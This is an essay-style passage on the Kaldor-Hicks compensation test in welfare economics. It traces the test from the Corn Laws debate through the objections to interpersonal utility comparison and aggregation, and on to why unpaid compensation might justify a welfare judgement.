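# Kaldor-Hicks compensation tests and the justification of aggregate welfare judgements when compensation is not paid

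## The compensation test and the problem it was meant to solve

The Kaldor-Hicks compensation test is a rule in welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks policies by how well off they leave people. A change passes if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test in two 1939 papers. DeMartino (2015) observes in *Harming Irreparably* that economists widely regard cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's gains and losses in money, as an application of the test.

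Almost every policy harms somebody. A bypass can take trade from a café, and cheap imports can put a farmer out of business. An economist who could recommend only harmless changes would recommend almost nothing, so a rule that tolerates losers is attractive. But when compensation is hypothetical, the gainers could pay the losers but do not, so the losers remain worse off. It is not obvious how the mere possibility of payment could support an aggregate welfare judgement, the claim that a group as a whole is better off even though some of its members have lost.

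### Adding up satisfactions

Earlier economists had a more direct route to such verdicts. Nineteenth-century utilitarians, according to Allan Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, thought of a person's satisfaction, or utility, as something measurable in principle, much like weight, and in units common to everyone. Write A(x) for Adam's utility in situation x and E(x) for Eve's. Society is then better off in situation y than in x exactly when

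A(y) + E(y) > A(x) + E(x).

The rule allows a change that makes Adam worse off, provided that Eve gains more than he loses. It therefore depends on interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements about whether one person's gain in wellbeing is larger or smaller than another person's loss.

The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave this tradition its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he still held that a man's economic welfare consists of his utilities, meaning his satisfactions. If an extra pound adds less to a rich man's satisfaction than to a poor man's, then moving the pound from the rich man to the poor man raises the total. According to Rothbard's hostile account in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), the school's favourite example of this reasoning was a progressive income tax.

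Hicks (1939) pointed out in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that in practice, when Pigou and his teacher Alfred Marshall calculated their totals, they ignored the difference between what money means to the rich and to the poor, though their own principles required them to count it.

In *Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins denied that sums of different people's welfare had any scientific standing. According to Scarantino's *Values in Economic Science*, a significant and vocal part of the profession rejected Robbins's strict requirements in the years before 1939. Hicks disagreed with Robbins only in part, if at all. He had until recently accepted that welfare economics must vary with the economist's values, so that a liberal and a socialist would each have their own. He found this "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept", and feared that economists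 who gave up judging policy would bring about "the euthanasia of our science".

### What the Pareto criterion leaves out

Economists could still accept Robbins's criticism and call a change an improvement if it made at least one person better off and no one worse off. Such a change is called a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. To recognise one, an economist needs to know only which situation each person prefers, and doesn't have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss because no one loses.

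Hicks used this idea to define an optimum as a position in which no permitted change can make one person better off without making another worse off. He acknowledged that this definition settles little, because an economy has indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth, and the definition offers no way to choose among them. Society can reach only some of these optima from any given starting point without hurting anyone.

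A worse difficulty is that no simple economic reform is a Pareto improvement. Hicks observed that any ordinary policy change in a market economy moves prices, which benefits people on one side of the market and harms people on the other. The problem is even starker in law. Glick and Lozada (2021) point out in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* that American courts hear only real disputes over real injuries, so every ruling has a loser and the Pareto criterion cannot rank one ruling against another.

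### Kaldor and the Corn Laws

Kaldor's proposal grew out of an argument about the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain until 1846 and kept bread expensive and farmland profitable. Repeal helped people who bought bread but hurt landowners. In 1938 the Oxford economist Roy Harrod used repeal to show what economists would have to give up if they followed Robbins. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued that one could say the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Robbins held that there was no scientific basis for doing so. Robbins (1938) replied in a friendly spirit in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* and thought the disagreement had very slight practical implications.

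Kaldor replied in a short note of 1939 that the economist did not need the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that repeal costs the landlords £40 a year in rent and is worth £60 a year to the buyers of bread. If the buyers paid the landlords £50 a year, both groups would be £10 a year better off than under the Corn Laws. No one has to judge whether a pound means more to a labourer than to a duke. In a passage that Feldman quotes, Kaldor wrote that it is "quite sufficient" for the economist to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after compensating every loser in full.

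Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should receive the money was "a political question" on which an economist had no special authority. In a longer extract in DeMartino, he goes further and calls the landlords' fate "wholly irrelevant" to the arguments for free trade, because the benefits of free trade would survive even if the landlords were compensated for all their losses. But this shows only that compensation is affordable, not that the landlords' fate is irrelevant to how things go if no one compensates them.

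Repeal of the Corn Laws may not have produced the surplus Kaldor assumed. Irwin and Chepeliev (2021) modelled repeal using a detailed table of the British economy in 1841. They found that it left Britain's overall welfare roughly unchanged, because the terms on which Britain traded with other countries worsened enough to offset the gains in efficiency. Landowners lost, while labourers and owners of capital gained slightly. By income, the top tenth lost and the other nine tenths gained. If those estimates are right, the buyers of bread would have had little or no surplus left after compensating the landlords, so it is doubtful that the standard illustration of the test passes it. Someone willing to compare people's welfare, and to give a poor family's shilling more weight than a landlord's, would have had a stronger case for repeal. The estimates don't undermine the logic of Kaldor's argument,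 which needs only some reform with a surplus large enough to share.

### What Hicks added

Hicks took up Kaldor's idea within months and built a general theory on it. He compared the economist's problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all worked on different principles. One could throw them away and use one's own, the way of "the prophet and the social reformer". One could average them, as Marshall and Pigou had, but an average needs weights, and equal weights are just one choice among many. Or one could, like Kaldor, look for changes that would raise some readings and lower none.

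Hicks first calls a reorganisation "permitted" if it damages nobody. Midway through the paper, after conceding that every reform damages somebody, he redefines a permitted reorganisation as one that will "allow of compensation being paid" and still show a net advantage. He justifies the change by saying that we can always suppose that the government compensates the losers through taxes and public spending. The redefinition is decisive because it extends the theory from changes with no losers to changes whose losers could have been compensated.

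Hicks applies the method to a firm that may no longer be needed. To find what society would lose by closing it, he adds the compensation its customers would need for the missing product to what its workers and owners would need for any fall in earnings. Under perfect competition, nothing offsets this loss. Under imperfect competition, the labour and capital may produce more value elsewhere than they earn there, and that excess can outweigh the loss. Every quantity in the calculation is a sum that would leave someone no worse off, and Hicks never compares two people's satisfactions.

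Hicks claimed that the result put welfare economics on "a secure basis", immune from the objections that had discredited the older theory. He was more troubled than Kaldor by the failure to pay compensation. Most past reforms had gone through without it, and economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He did not conclude that losers should always be compensated, because that was a question of distribution, on which he saw no generally acceptable principle. But he advised economists to consider each reform together with some measure of compensation, to count any output lost through the compensation itself, and to endorse the reform only if they judged the total effects to be good. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with his claim of immunity, because an economist who judges whether the total effects are good is again weighing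 winners against losers.

### Pareto's own view

Pareto had already tested changes by the possibility of compensation before 1939, in an 1894 article that Mornati (2013) reconstructs in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*. His colleagues Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone had objected that he was summing different people's satisfactions, which have no common unit. His revised argument starts from a small change in methods of production. Let λ be a person's gain from the change, measured as a quantity of some one good, and let φ be the satisfaction that person would get from one more unit of the good. The person's change in satisfaction is then λ × φ. These products cannot be added across people because φ has a different unit for each person, but the λs can be added because they are all amounts of the same good. As long as the sum of the λs is positive, the gainers can compensate the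 losers. When it falls to zero, they no longer can, and society has reached the maximum.

Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), in *Pareto's compensation principle*, argue that Pareto thought compensation had to be paid, and that in the 1894 article it bears on policy only if it is. Kemp (2009), in *Vilfredo Pareto's Principle of Compensation*, defended the same reading while acknowledging that scholars were still debating it. The argument with the λs is consistent with or without that requirement. To locate a maximum, Pareto needed to know only where compensation stops being possible, so the argument doesn't show how he would have judged a move towards the maximum that left the losers unpaid.

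An example from the same article slightly supports Kemp. A society has a total of 100, of which one man, Caius, has 10. Someone wants Caius to have 20. Interfering with production would give him 20 but shrink the total to 80, leaving 60 for everyone else, whereas a direct transfer would leave them 80. Like Kaldor, Pareto separated production from distribution, but in Pareto's example the transfer takes place. If Kemp is right, economists have attached Pareto's name to a use of compensation that he rejected.

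### The terms defined

The table sets out the main terms, using a bypass that takes passing trade from a café. The figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto improvement | A change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off | The bypass opens, drivers save time, and they make good the café's losses |
| Potential Pareto improvement | A change that would become a Pareto improvement if gainers added suitable payments to losers | The bypass opens, drivers save time, and the café gets nothing |
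| Willingness to pay | The most a person would give up to obtain a change | Drivers would pay up to £60 for the bypass |
| Willingness to accept | The least a person would take in return for putting up with a change | The café owner would put up with the bypass for £40 |
| Kaldor test | After the change, could the gainers repay the losers in full and still be better off than before? | Drivers could hand over £40 and keep £20 of benefit |
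| Hicks test | Before the change, are the losers unable to pay the gainers enough to give it up? | The owner can offer £40 at most, and drivers want at least £60 |

Both money measures also apply to a change that someone wants to stop or agrees to forgo. *Welfare Economics* illustrates this with the price of oranges. If the price falls from six cents to four, the measures are what a buyer would pay for the right to buy at four and what the buyer would accept to go on paying six. If it rises from six cents to nine, they are what the buyer would accept to put up with nine and what the buyer would pay to keep the old price. The two amounts in each case generally differ, partly because people can pay only out of what they have, while no such limit applies to what they may require.

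For this reason the Kaldor test and the Hicks test can disagree. Suppose an airline would pay up to £300 for an airfield and would accept no less than £300 to forgo it. A villager would accept no less than £500 to live with the noise but can afford at most £200 to prevent it. The airfield fails the Kaldor test because the airline's gain is too small to compensate the villager, but it passes the Hicks test because the villager cannot pay the airline enough to forgo it.

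The names of the two tests can mislead readers about their history. The two papers of 1939 contain only one test, now called the Kaldor test, which Hicks credited to Kaldor. The reversed form, which writers such as Glick and Lozada now call the Hicks test, came later. DeMartino considers the differences among compensation tests technical rather than normative. That is fair enough with regard to payment, since a change can pass either test even if the losers receive nothing.

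### Three claims

Economists have used the fact that a policy passes the compensation test to support quite different kinds of claims. The most modest is that output could be shared so that everybody gains. This claim is about production, preferences and feasible transfers, and it can be true even if the landlords are ruined. Graaff (1989) makes a similar claim in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concluding that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency.

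A stronger claim is that society is better off. This is an aggregate welfare judgement about the society that actually results, where the losers are not compensated, rather than the one that a transfer would have produced. The claim that the change ought to be made is stronger still. Someone could agree that Britain as a whole gained from repeal and still think that Parliament owed the landlords something first, or that another reform would have done as much good with smaller losses to them.

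It is easy to move from one of these claims to the next without noticing. Feldman, summarising the test, makes all three in one sentence when he writes that if the gainers could in theory compensate the losers, the move "is desirable" and the new situation is better for society. Hicks himself, in a 1941 paper that DeMartino quotes, began with an objective test of "productive efficiency" and ended by calling whatever passed it "an unequivocal improvement". In the invented Corn Law figures, £60 exceeds £40 whether or not anyone pays the landlords, so output could be shared to everyone's advantage. It is much less clear that this is any reason to call Britain better off, or to vote for repeal, while the landlords are still £40 worse off.

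## Objections to adding up different people's utilities

The claim that Britain gained from the repeal of the Corn Laws because buyers of bread gained more than landlords lost faces two objections. The measurement objection is that nobody can establish which change in satisfaction is larger. The moral objection is that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, even if an economist could measure both exactly. Writers often treat the two as one because both count against the utilitarian sum. But better measurement would answer only the measurement objection, and giving up comparisons of satisfaction does not answer the moral one.

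### Whose satisfaction is greater?

Robbins (1932) explained the measurement problem by contrasting two disagreements. Suppose two observers disagree about whether a man, A, prefers one good to another at given prices. They can ask him, or offer him the choice and watch what he does. Now suppose they disagree about how A's satisfaction from £1,000 a year compares with B's from £2,000. Asking does not help, because A and B may each insist that his own satisfaction is greater. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither man can look into the other's mind.

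Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons every day, but he thought they rested on convention. Western democracies, he wrote, assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of an inferior caste, his hosts could not refute him, though they could call the view hateful. In 1938 Robbins still thought his own comparisons "more like judgments of value" than statements of fact.

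The same reasoning undercuts the usual argument for taking from the rich to give to the poor. Under the law of diminishing marginal utility, the more of a good a person has, the less that person values another unit of it. Because the law only compares valuations made by the same person, it doesn't imply that a rich man values his last pound less than a poor man values his. Economists can explain prices without comparing different people's satisfaction. To explain why a customer buys a loaf for sixpence, they need to know how the customer and the baker each rank the loaf against other uses of sixpence, but not which of them enjoys the exchange more.

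Suppose a reform lowers Adam's utility by 2 units and raises Eve's by 3, so the total rises by 1. If an economist doubles every number on Adam's scale, his preferences are unchanged, but he now loses 4 units and the total falls by 1. This is why Hicks, in his comparison with thermometers, would not accept equal weights as neutral. Someone who adds the raw figures has already decided how much a unit on Adam's scale counts relative to a unit on Eve's.

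*The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* considers a proposal to derive a common scale from people's rankings by counting how many alternatives each person ranks above and below an option. The count is arbitrary because there is no single correct way to divide the world into alternatives, and once gambles are included there are infinitely many on either side. It would also depend on how many alternatives a person can imagine, which has no moral importance. The main attempt to rescue a scale based on rankings uses what the economist Kenneth Arrow called judgements of extended sympathy, in which an observer ranks being Adam in one situation against being Eve in another. These judgements do yield a common scale, but Robbins's visitor could make them too, and he would rank the positions differently.

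Still, Robbins's examples don't establish that comparisons are groundless. The visitor is making a claim about how people feel, and he should give some evidence for it, such as a difference in behaviour or in the nervous system. If he has none, his hosts have a reason to doubt him even though they cannot prove him wrong. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and argued that people could hardly understand other minds without comparing them with their own. Robbins also relied on value neutrality and on Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", but Mongin (2018) dismisses both arguments as essentially unrelated to Robbins's very strong conclusion. Mongin adds that the separation Robbins wanted clashed with the basic assumptions of the new welfare economics, the school that Kaldor and Hicks founded.

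### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Arrow showed how little economists can do if they accept Robbins's restriction and work only with rankings. He looked for a rule that would turn everyone's ranking of the possible states of society into a single ranking for society as a whole. As Sen explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his Nobel lecture of 1998, Arrow imposed four conditions that look very mild:

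- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete and consistent ranking for society.
- **Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Independence.** Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y, and not on what they think of other alternatives.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

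Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, two or more. Majority voting, for example, fails the consistency requirement when people divide a cake and each wants the largest possible share. The table shows three made-up divisions of 100 units among three people.

| Division | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 20 |
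| Y | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Z | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Ben and Cat prefer Y to X, Ann and Cat prefer Z to Y, and Ann and Ben prefer X to Z. Whichever division the group adopts, a majority prefers a different one.

Sen argues that Arrow's impossibility result comes from the information Arrow left out, so it does not show that judgements about the welfare of a whole society are incoherent. Arrow had followed the consensus of the 1940s that interpersonal comparisons are meaningless, and his conditions together limit society to something like voting. If £100 is transferred from a rich man to a poor woman, one person is in favour and one is against, and the same is true of the reverse transfer. A rule that uses only people's rankings cannot distinguish the two cases.

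Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still holds with cardinal utilities, which measure the size of each person's gains and losses on that person's own scale, as long as nobody compares the scales. But ordinal comparisons between people are enough to escape the theorem. If an observer can say who is worse off than whom, even without saying by how much, society can rank states by the position of the worst-off person in each. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, argued similarly about income distribution that without such comparisons, the only possible social orderings are dictatorial, so there can be no ethical measure of inequality.

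The Kaldor test does not meet Arrow's conditions either. Under the test, whether repealing the Corn Laws is an improvement depends on how people would rank a third situation, in which the laws are repealed and the landlords receive compensation. Arrow's independence condition rules out using that ranking. The test thus avoids interpersonal comparisons by relying on people's preferences about a situation that does not occur.

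### Rough comparisons

If comparisons are necessary, they need not be exact. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. One can be confident of this even if one cannot match Nero's utility unit for unit with anyone else's.

Sen calls this partial comparability. Suppose Adam again loses 2 units on his own scale while Eve gains 5 on hers, and we know only that one of his units is worth between half and twice one of hers. His loss is then worth between 1 and 4 of her units, so the total rises whatever the true exchange rate. If Eve gained only 3, the total would rise at some rates and fall at others, and we would have to withhold judgement. But under many policies the gains and losses are not this close, and Sen found that quite limited comparability is often adequate for a decision.

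Sen also questions whether satisfaction is the right thing to compare. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time may adjust their desires to what they can get and take pleasure in small things, so a measure of pleasure or desire would understate how badly off they are. John Rawls compared people's shares of primary goods, which are resources, such as income, that are useful whatever one's aims. Sen prefers to compare capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, because people differ, for example through disability, in how well they can turn resources into a good life. Observers can check many capabilities without knowing what anyone thinks or feels.

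Choosing what to compare is an ethical decision. In later work, Hammond openly treats interpersonal comparisons as ethical judgements about what society should choose. He thus accepts Robbins's point that they are not pure measurements, but denies that economists should therefore do without them. On this view, a test that avoids such comparisons loses much of its appeal, because the judgement that society is better off is partly ethical anyway.

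### The separateness of persons

Robbins wrote that even if economists could show that a policy increased total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out. That inference "would beg the whole question" whether society has a duty to increase satisfaction in this sense.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians treat the gains and losses of a whole society as if they fell within a single life. It is reasonable to accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person bears the pain and gets the relief. But when Adam suffers so that Eve can benefit, there is no one for whom the benefit makes the suffering worthwhile. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity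 that undergoes a sacrifice for its own greater good, only individual people, some of whom are used for the benefit of others.

Rawls and Nozick drew opposite conclusions about policy from the separateness of persons. Rawls wanted institutions to favour the worst off, whereas Nozick condemned taxing some people to benefit others as a violation of the taxpayers' rights. The separateness of persons therefore does not by itself determine what a government should do. Even a utilitarian can accept it, by saying that Eve's gain does not compensate Adam but may still be a stronger reason for the policy than his loss is against it. The objection is most damaging to someone who infers from "the gain is larger" that "the loss has been made good", and an economist who speaks of compensation that nobody pays risks making this inference.

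Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected even the claim that a larger total gives a stronger reason. In his main example, six people will die without a drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and each of the others needs a fifth of it. Most people think that, other things being equal, the owner of the drug ought to save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, so that each of the six has an even chance of survival, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

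Taurek begins with a case in which David is the owner's friend. Many people think that the owner may save David. But Taurek argues that if the five deaths were so much worse that the owner had a duty to prevent them, fondness for David could not cancel that duty. An army doctor with a duty to treat five soldiers would still have that duty even if the doctor preferred to treat a foreign friend.

Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David, and that someone urges him to give it up because five deaths are worse than one. David can reply, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and each of the others can say the same about theirs, but nobody suffers five deaths. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug, and that a third party who owned it could rightly take David's side.

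He reasons the same way about pain. If sparing one person a minor headache is no reason for a stranger to endure something much worse, neither is sparing many people minor headaches, because their headaches "[do] not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine".

This reasoning leads Taurek to conclude that a bystander who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm may choose the arm, which most people will find hard to accept. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) sets out the argument for this in two premises: the owner of the arm would be permitted to save it, and what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do. Parfit's reply depends on whether there is a relevant difference between the owner and us. One obvious difference is that the owner would lose an arm by saving the stranger's life, while we would lose nothing. Morality may allow people to refuse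 a great sacrifice of their own without allowing bystanders to refuse it on their behalf. If so, David may keep his drug, but a neutral owner of the drug should still save the five.

I think this weakens Taurek's route from David's choice to everybody else's, but it leaves the question about headaches open.

### Harsanyi's case for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi defended adding up people's utilities by deriving it from premises that contain no reference to sums. The premises are about lotteries, which are prospects that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

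1. Each person's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Numbers U₁, U₂ and so on can then represent those preferences, so that a person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
2. Society's preferences among lotteries obey the same axioms, with numbers W.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

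Harsanyi's aggregation theorem states that W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

If society also prefers whatever benefits some people and harms nobody, all the weights are positive.

The case of two people shows why. The third premise implies that W can depend only on the two people's utilities. Suppose that one outcome gives Adam 1 and Eve 0, and another gives Adam 0 and Eve 1. A fair coin toss between these outcomes gives each person an expected utility of ½, so society must be indifferent between the toss and an outcome that gives each of them ½ for certain. The second premise implies that the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two unequal outcomes, so the certain outcome must have that average value too. The same reasoning applies to any two pairs of utilities, so the value of W at their midpoint must be the average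 of its values at the two pairs. Only a weighted sum of the utilities (plus a constant) has this property.

In this example, someone who cares about equality may think it better for Adam and Eve to have ½ each than for one to have everything and the other nothing, but the premises rule out that view. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the premises also give no weight to fair procedures. If it is equally good to give an indivisible prize to Adam or to Eve, then by the second premise a coin toss between them is no better than handing it to Adam. Anyone who sees some merit in Taurek's coin therefore has a reason to doubt that society's preferences should obey the same axioms as an individual's.

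Even if all the premises are granted, the step from a weighted sum to utilitarianism is controversial. Mongin (1994) reports two objections of Sen's. The first is that utilitarians need a measure of individual utility whose meaning doesn't depend on the theorem. Harsanyi's numbers represent choices among lotteries. If Adam is cautious about risking his wellbeing, his numbers will reflect that caution as well as how well off he is, so adding them to other people's does not give a sum of wellbeing. The second is that the weights should all equal one and not depend on the utility functions being added. In the theorem, doubling Adam's scale halves his weight, so Hicks's question about which weights to use is still unanswered. Mongin thought the second objection had a clear answer but the first was subtler, and he noted that John Weymark had endorsed the first in 1991.

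### Many small benefits and one grave loss

Adding up utilities is hardest to defend when very many people each gain a tiny amount. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, while waiting for the match to end could take up to an hour. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching. On any view that adds up benefits, some number of viewers is large enough to justify leaving him there.

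This objection depends on interpersonal comparisons, since it assumes that Jones's pain is far worse than a viewer's disappointment. Sen remarks that critics in the 1930s attacked utilitarians for making such comparisons, when they could have attacked them for ignoring distribution, as Rawls later did. By rejecting the comparisons, the critics discarded the information they would have needed to complain about distribution.

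Some philosophers respond by limiting aggregation rather than abandoning it. In a 2014 article, Alex Voorhoeve proposed adding up people's claims to help only if each is close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side. A viewer's claim is not close enough to Jones's, so no number of viewers can outweigh him. But a large number of people who would each lose a hand might outweigh one person who would die. This fits what many people believe about both cases, and the number of people can still matter in Taurek's example, where all six claims are equal.

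Two harms can each be close in seriousness to a third without being close to each other. Suppose that saving a thousand hands is better than saving one life, and that sparing a million people a broken wrist is better than saving the thousand hands. If a broken wrist is too minor to set against a life, then saving the life is better than sparing the wrists, and the three judgements form a cycle. A defender can reply that what we ought to do depends on which options are available. That may be acceptable for choosing between particular people, but it makes it hard to say which outcome is better for society, and an aggregate welfare judgement requires such a ranking.

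Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that the conflict runs deeper than any one proposal. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, state a version with five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If everyone is better off in x than in y, x is better |
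| Acyclicity | Judgements of "better than" never run in a circle |
| Replication invariance | Copying the whole population the same number of times in both x and y does not change which is better |
| Minimal aggregation | A small enough loss to one person is worth accepting for large enough gains to everyone else |
| Minimal non-aggregative priority | For any gain to a worst-off person, some loss to each of the best off is small enough to be worth accepting, however many of them there are |

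No ranking satisfies all five. The theorem assumes that benefits are fully measurable and comparable, so Robbins's problem has nothing to do with it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conflict arises. One poor person is at level 10 and nine rich people are at 100. By minimal aggregation, some exchange of a small loss for large gains is an improvement, so suppose it is an improvement if the poor person falls to 9 and the rich all rise to 110. Suppose also that raising a poor person from 9 to 9.9 is an improvement even if every rich person loses 0.1, however many rich people there are. Now make 101 copies of this society. By replication invariance, it is still an improvement if all 101 poor people fall to 9 and all 909 rich people rise to 110. Next, raise the poor to 9.9 one at a time, with every rich person losing 0.1 each time. After these 101 steps, the poor are at 9.9 and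 the rich, who have each lost 10.1, are at 99.9. Everybody is worse off than at the start, although every change counted as an improvement.

Familiar theories avoid the conflict by violating one condition or another. Utilitarianism violates the priority condition. So does the view that gives extra but limited weight to benefits for the worse off, because enough trivial benefits to the rich will still outweigh a serious loss to the poor. Leximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, and considers the next worst-off only to break ties. It violates minimal aggregation because it implies that we should forgo enormous benefits to millions of people to spare the worst-off person a pinprick.

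Another option is to give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule, the geometric Gini, that gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, the next 4, and so on down to the worst off. It ranks the distribution (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. If each society doubles in size, the order reverses, and (5, 5, 5, 5) ranks above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. They think replication invariance is too plausible to abandon, and it is odd that duplicating everyone in both societies should change which one ranks higher.

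Sakamoto (2023, revised January 2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, nevertheless gives up replication invariance. He distinguishes two forms of aggregation. In the quantitative form, large gains to some fixed number of people outweigh one person's small loss. He proves that this conflicts with minimal protection for the worst off even without replication invariance. In the ratio form, the large gains must go to a fixed share of the population, which is compatible with such protection without replication invariance.

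His proposed ranking combines two quantities. One is the sum of everyone's shortfalls below a poverty threshold, and the other is average wellbeing:

V = λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average of all uᵢ).

Here uᵢ is a person's wellbeing, θ is the threshold, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that varies with the size of the population. A poor person's shortfall counts in full however large the society is, while a rich person's gain affects only the average. Many small gains to the rich therefore need not outweigh a large loss to one poor person, but large gains to a large enough share of the population can outweigh a small loss to that person.

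Sakamoto acknowledges that the ranking still permits some grim exchanges. With λ at 0.2 and the threshold at 0, a vast society with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 ranks higher than one with that person at 0 and everyone else at 100. He suggests capping how much the gains of the well-off can count, but then large gains to people who are already comfortable become almost worthless. His ranking shows that a government can limit the aggregation of small benefits and still rank outcomes consistently, but it has to make moral choices about the threshold and the weight.

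### Paid and unpaid compensation

The Kaldor test also aggregates, but it adds up money instead of satisfaction. Suppose, using invented figures, that Jones would accept £100,000 to endure the shocks until the final whistle, and that each viewer would pay 10p to avoid the interruption. A million viewers would together pay exactly what Jones would accept. Five million could compensate him five times over, so leaving him in the transmitter room would pass the test.

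If the viewers pay him in full, neither objection applies. Nobody has to compare his pain with their pleasure, because he judges himself no worse off and they judge themselves better off. Nor does anyone bear a loss for other people's gains, since the person who suffers also receives the money. They may still disagree about how to share the surplus, but none of them has lost. Sakamoto makes a similar point about free trade, which can impose heavy losses on workers in domestic industries. If the gains are large enough to compensate them, he writes, a government can resolve the conflict by redistributing the gains and helping the workers move to growing industries.

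If the viewers keep their money, the calculation is the same and still involves no comparison of satisfactions, as Kaldor and Hicks intended. But Friedman, in *Utility*, points out that without the transfers some people gain and others lose, so calling the change good requires the same interpersonal comparison as Marshall's older method. The test only makes that comparison "less obvious". The moral objection also applies in full, because Jones endures the shocks and gets nothing for it.

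## Why a payment that is never made might count

Someone who relies on the Kaldor test to leave Jones in the transmitter room has to explain why the viewers' ability to compensate him would justify leaving him there even if they never pay. According to *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency*, economists have tried to derive the value of passing the test from the Pareto criteria. The full derivation has five steps.

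### The five steps

Let x be the status quo, y the change without compensation, and y* the same change with compensation.

1. y* is a Pareto improvement on x.
2. Pareto improvements make things better.
3. So y* is better than x.
4. y is no worse than y*.
5. So y is better than x.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Premise 1 restates that the change passes the Kaldor test, and premise 2 is the Pareto criterion, which even Robbins's followers could accept. That leaves premise 4, that y is no worse than y*. The only difference between the two is that the gainers have the money in y and the losers have it in y*. Each group therefore prefers a different outcome, and the Pareto criterion does not rank them. To accept premise 4, someone must judge that what the gainers keep matters at least as much as what the losers go without, which is the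 kind of judgement Kaldor and Hicks designed the test to avoid.

A defender might read premise 4 more weakly, as the claim that economists have no scientific basis for ranking y below y*. But then the last step fails. If y and y* are unranked, we cannot infer how y compares with x from the fact that y* is better than x. The Pareto criterion does not rank x and y either, because some people lose, and the test was supposed to supply that missing ranking.

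### The owner and the tenants

Suppose a landowner with an income of 10,000 a year fences off a pasture where ten tenants, each with an income of 100, graze their animals. The fence raises the owner's income by 120 and lowers each tenant's by 10. The owner could give every tenant 10 and still be 20 better off, so the fence passes the Kaldor test. It also passes the Hicks test, because the tenants would offer at most 100 in total to keep the pasture open and the owner would want at least 120.

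To judge whether the fence makes this small society better off, we need a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by the wellbeing levels of everyone in them. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, gives the example of summing the logarithms of people's incomes. Under this rule, a small gain counts in inverse proportion to the recipient's income, so an extra pound counts about a hundred times as much for a tenant as for the owner.

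| Situation | Owner's income | Each tenant's income | Total income | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: open pasture | 10,000 | 100 | 11,000 | 55.262 |
| y: fence, no payment | 10,120 | 90 | 11,020 | 54.220 |
| y*: fence, owner pays each tenant 10 | 10,020 | 100 | 11,020 | 55.264 |

Without payment, the owner's utility rises by about 0.012 and the tenants' combined utility falls by about 1.05. The owner would have to gain roughly 18,700 to make up for that fall, but needs to gain only a little more than 100 to pass the test.

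Premise 4 can look harmless because total income in the table is the same in y and y*, so the payment seems to change only who holds the money. But as Feldman points out in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, the imagined payments transfer goods or money, not utility. Keeping the 100 in y raises the owner's utility by about 0.010, while going without it lowers the tenants' utility by about 1.05.

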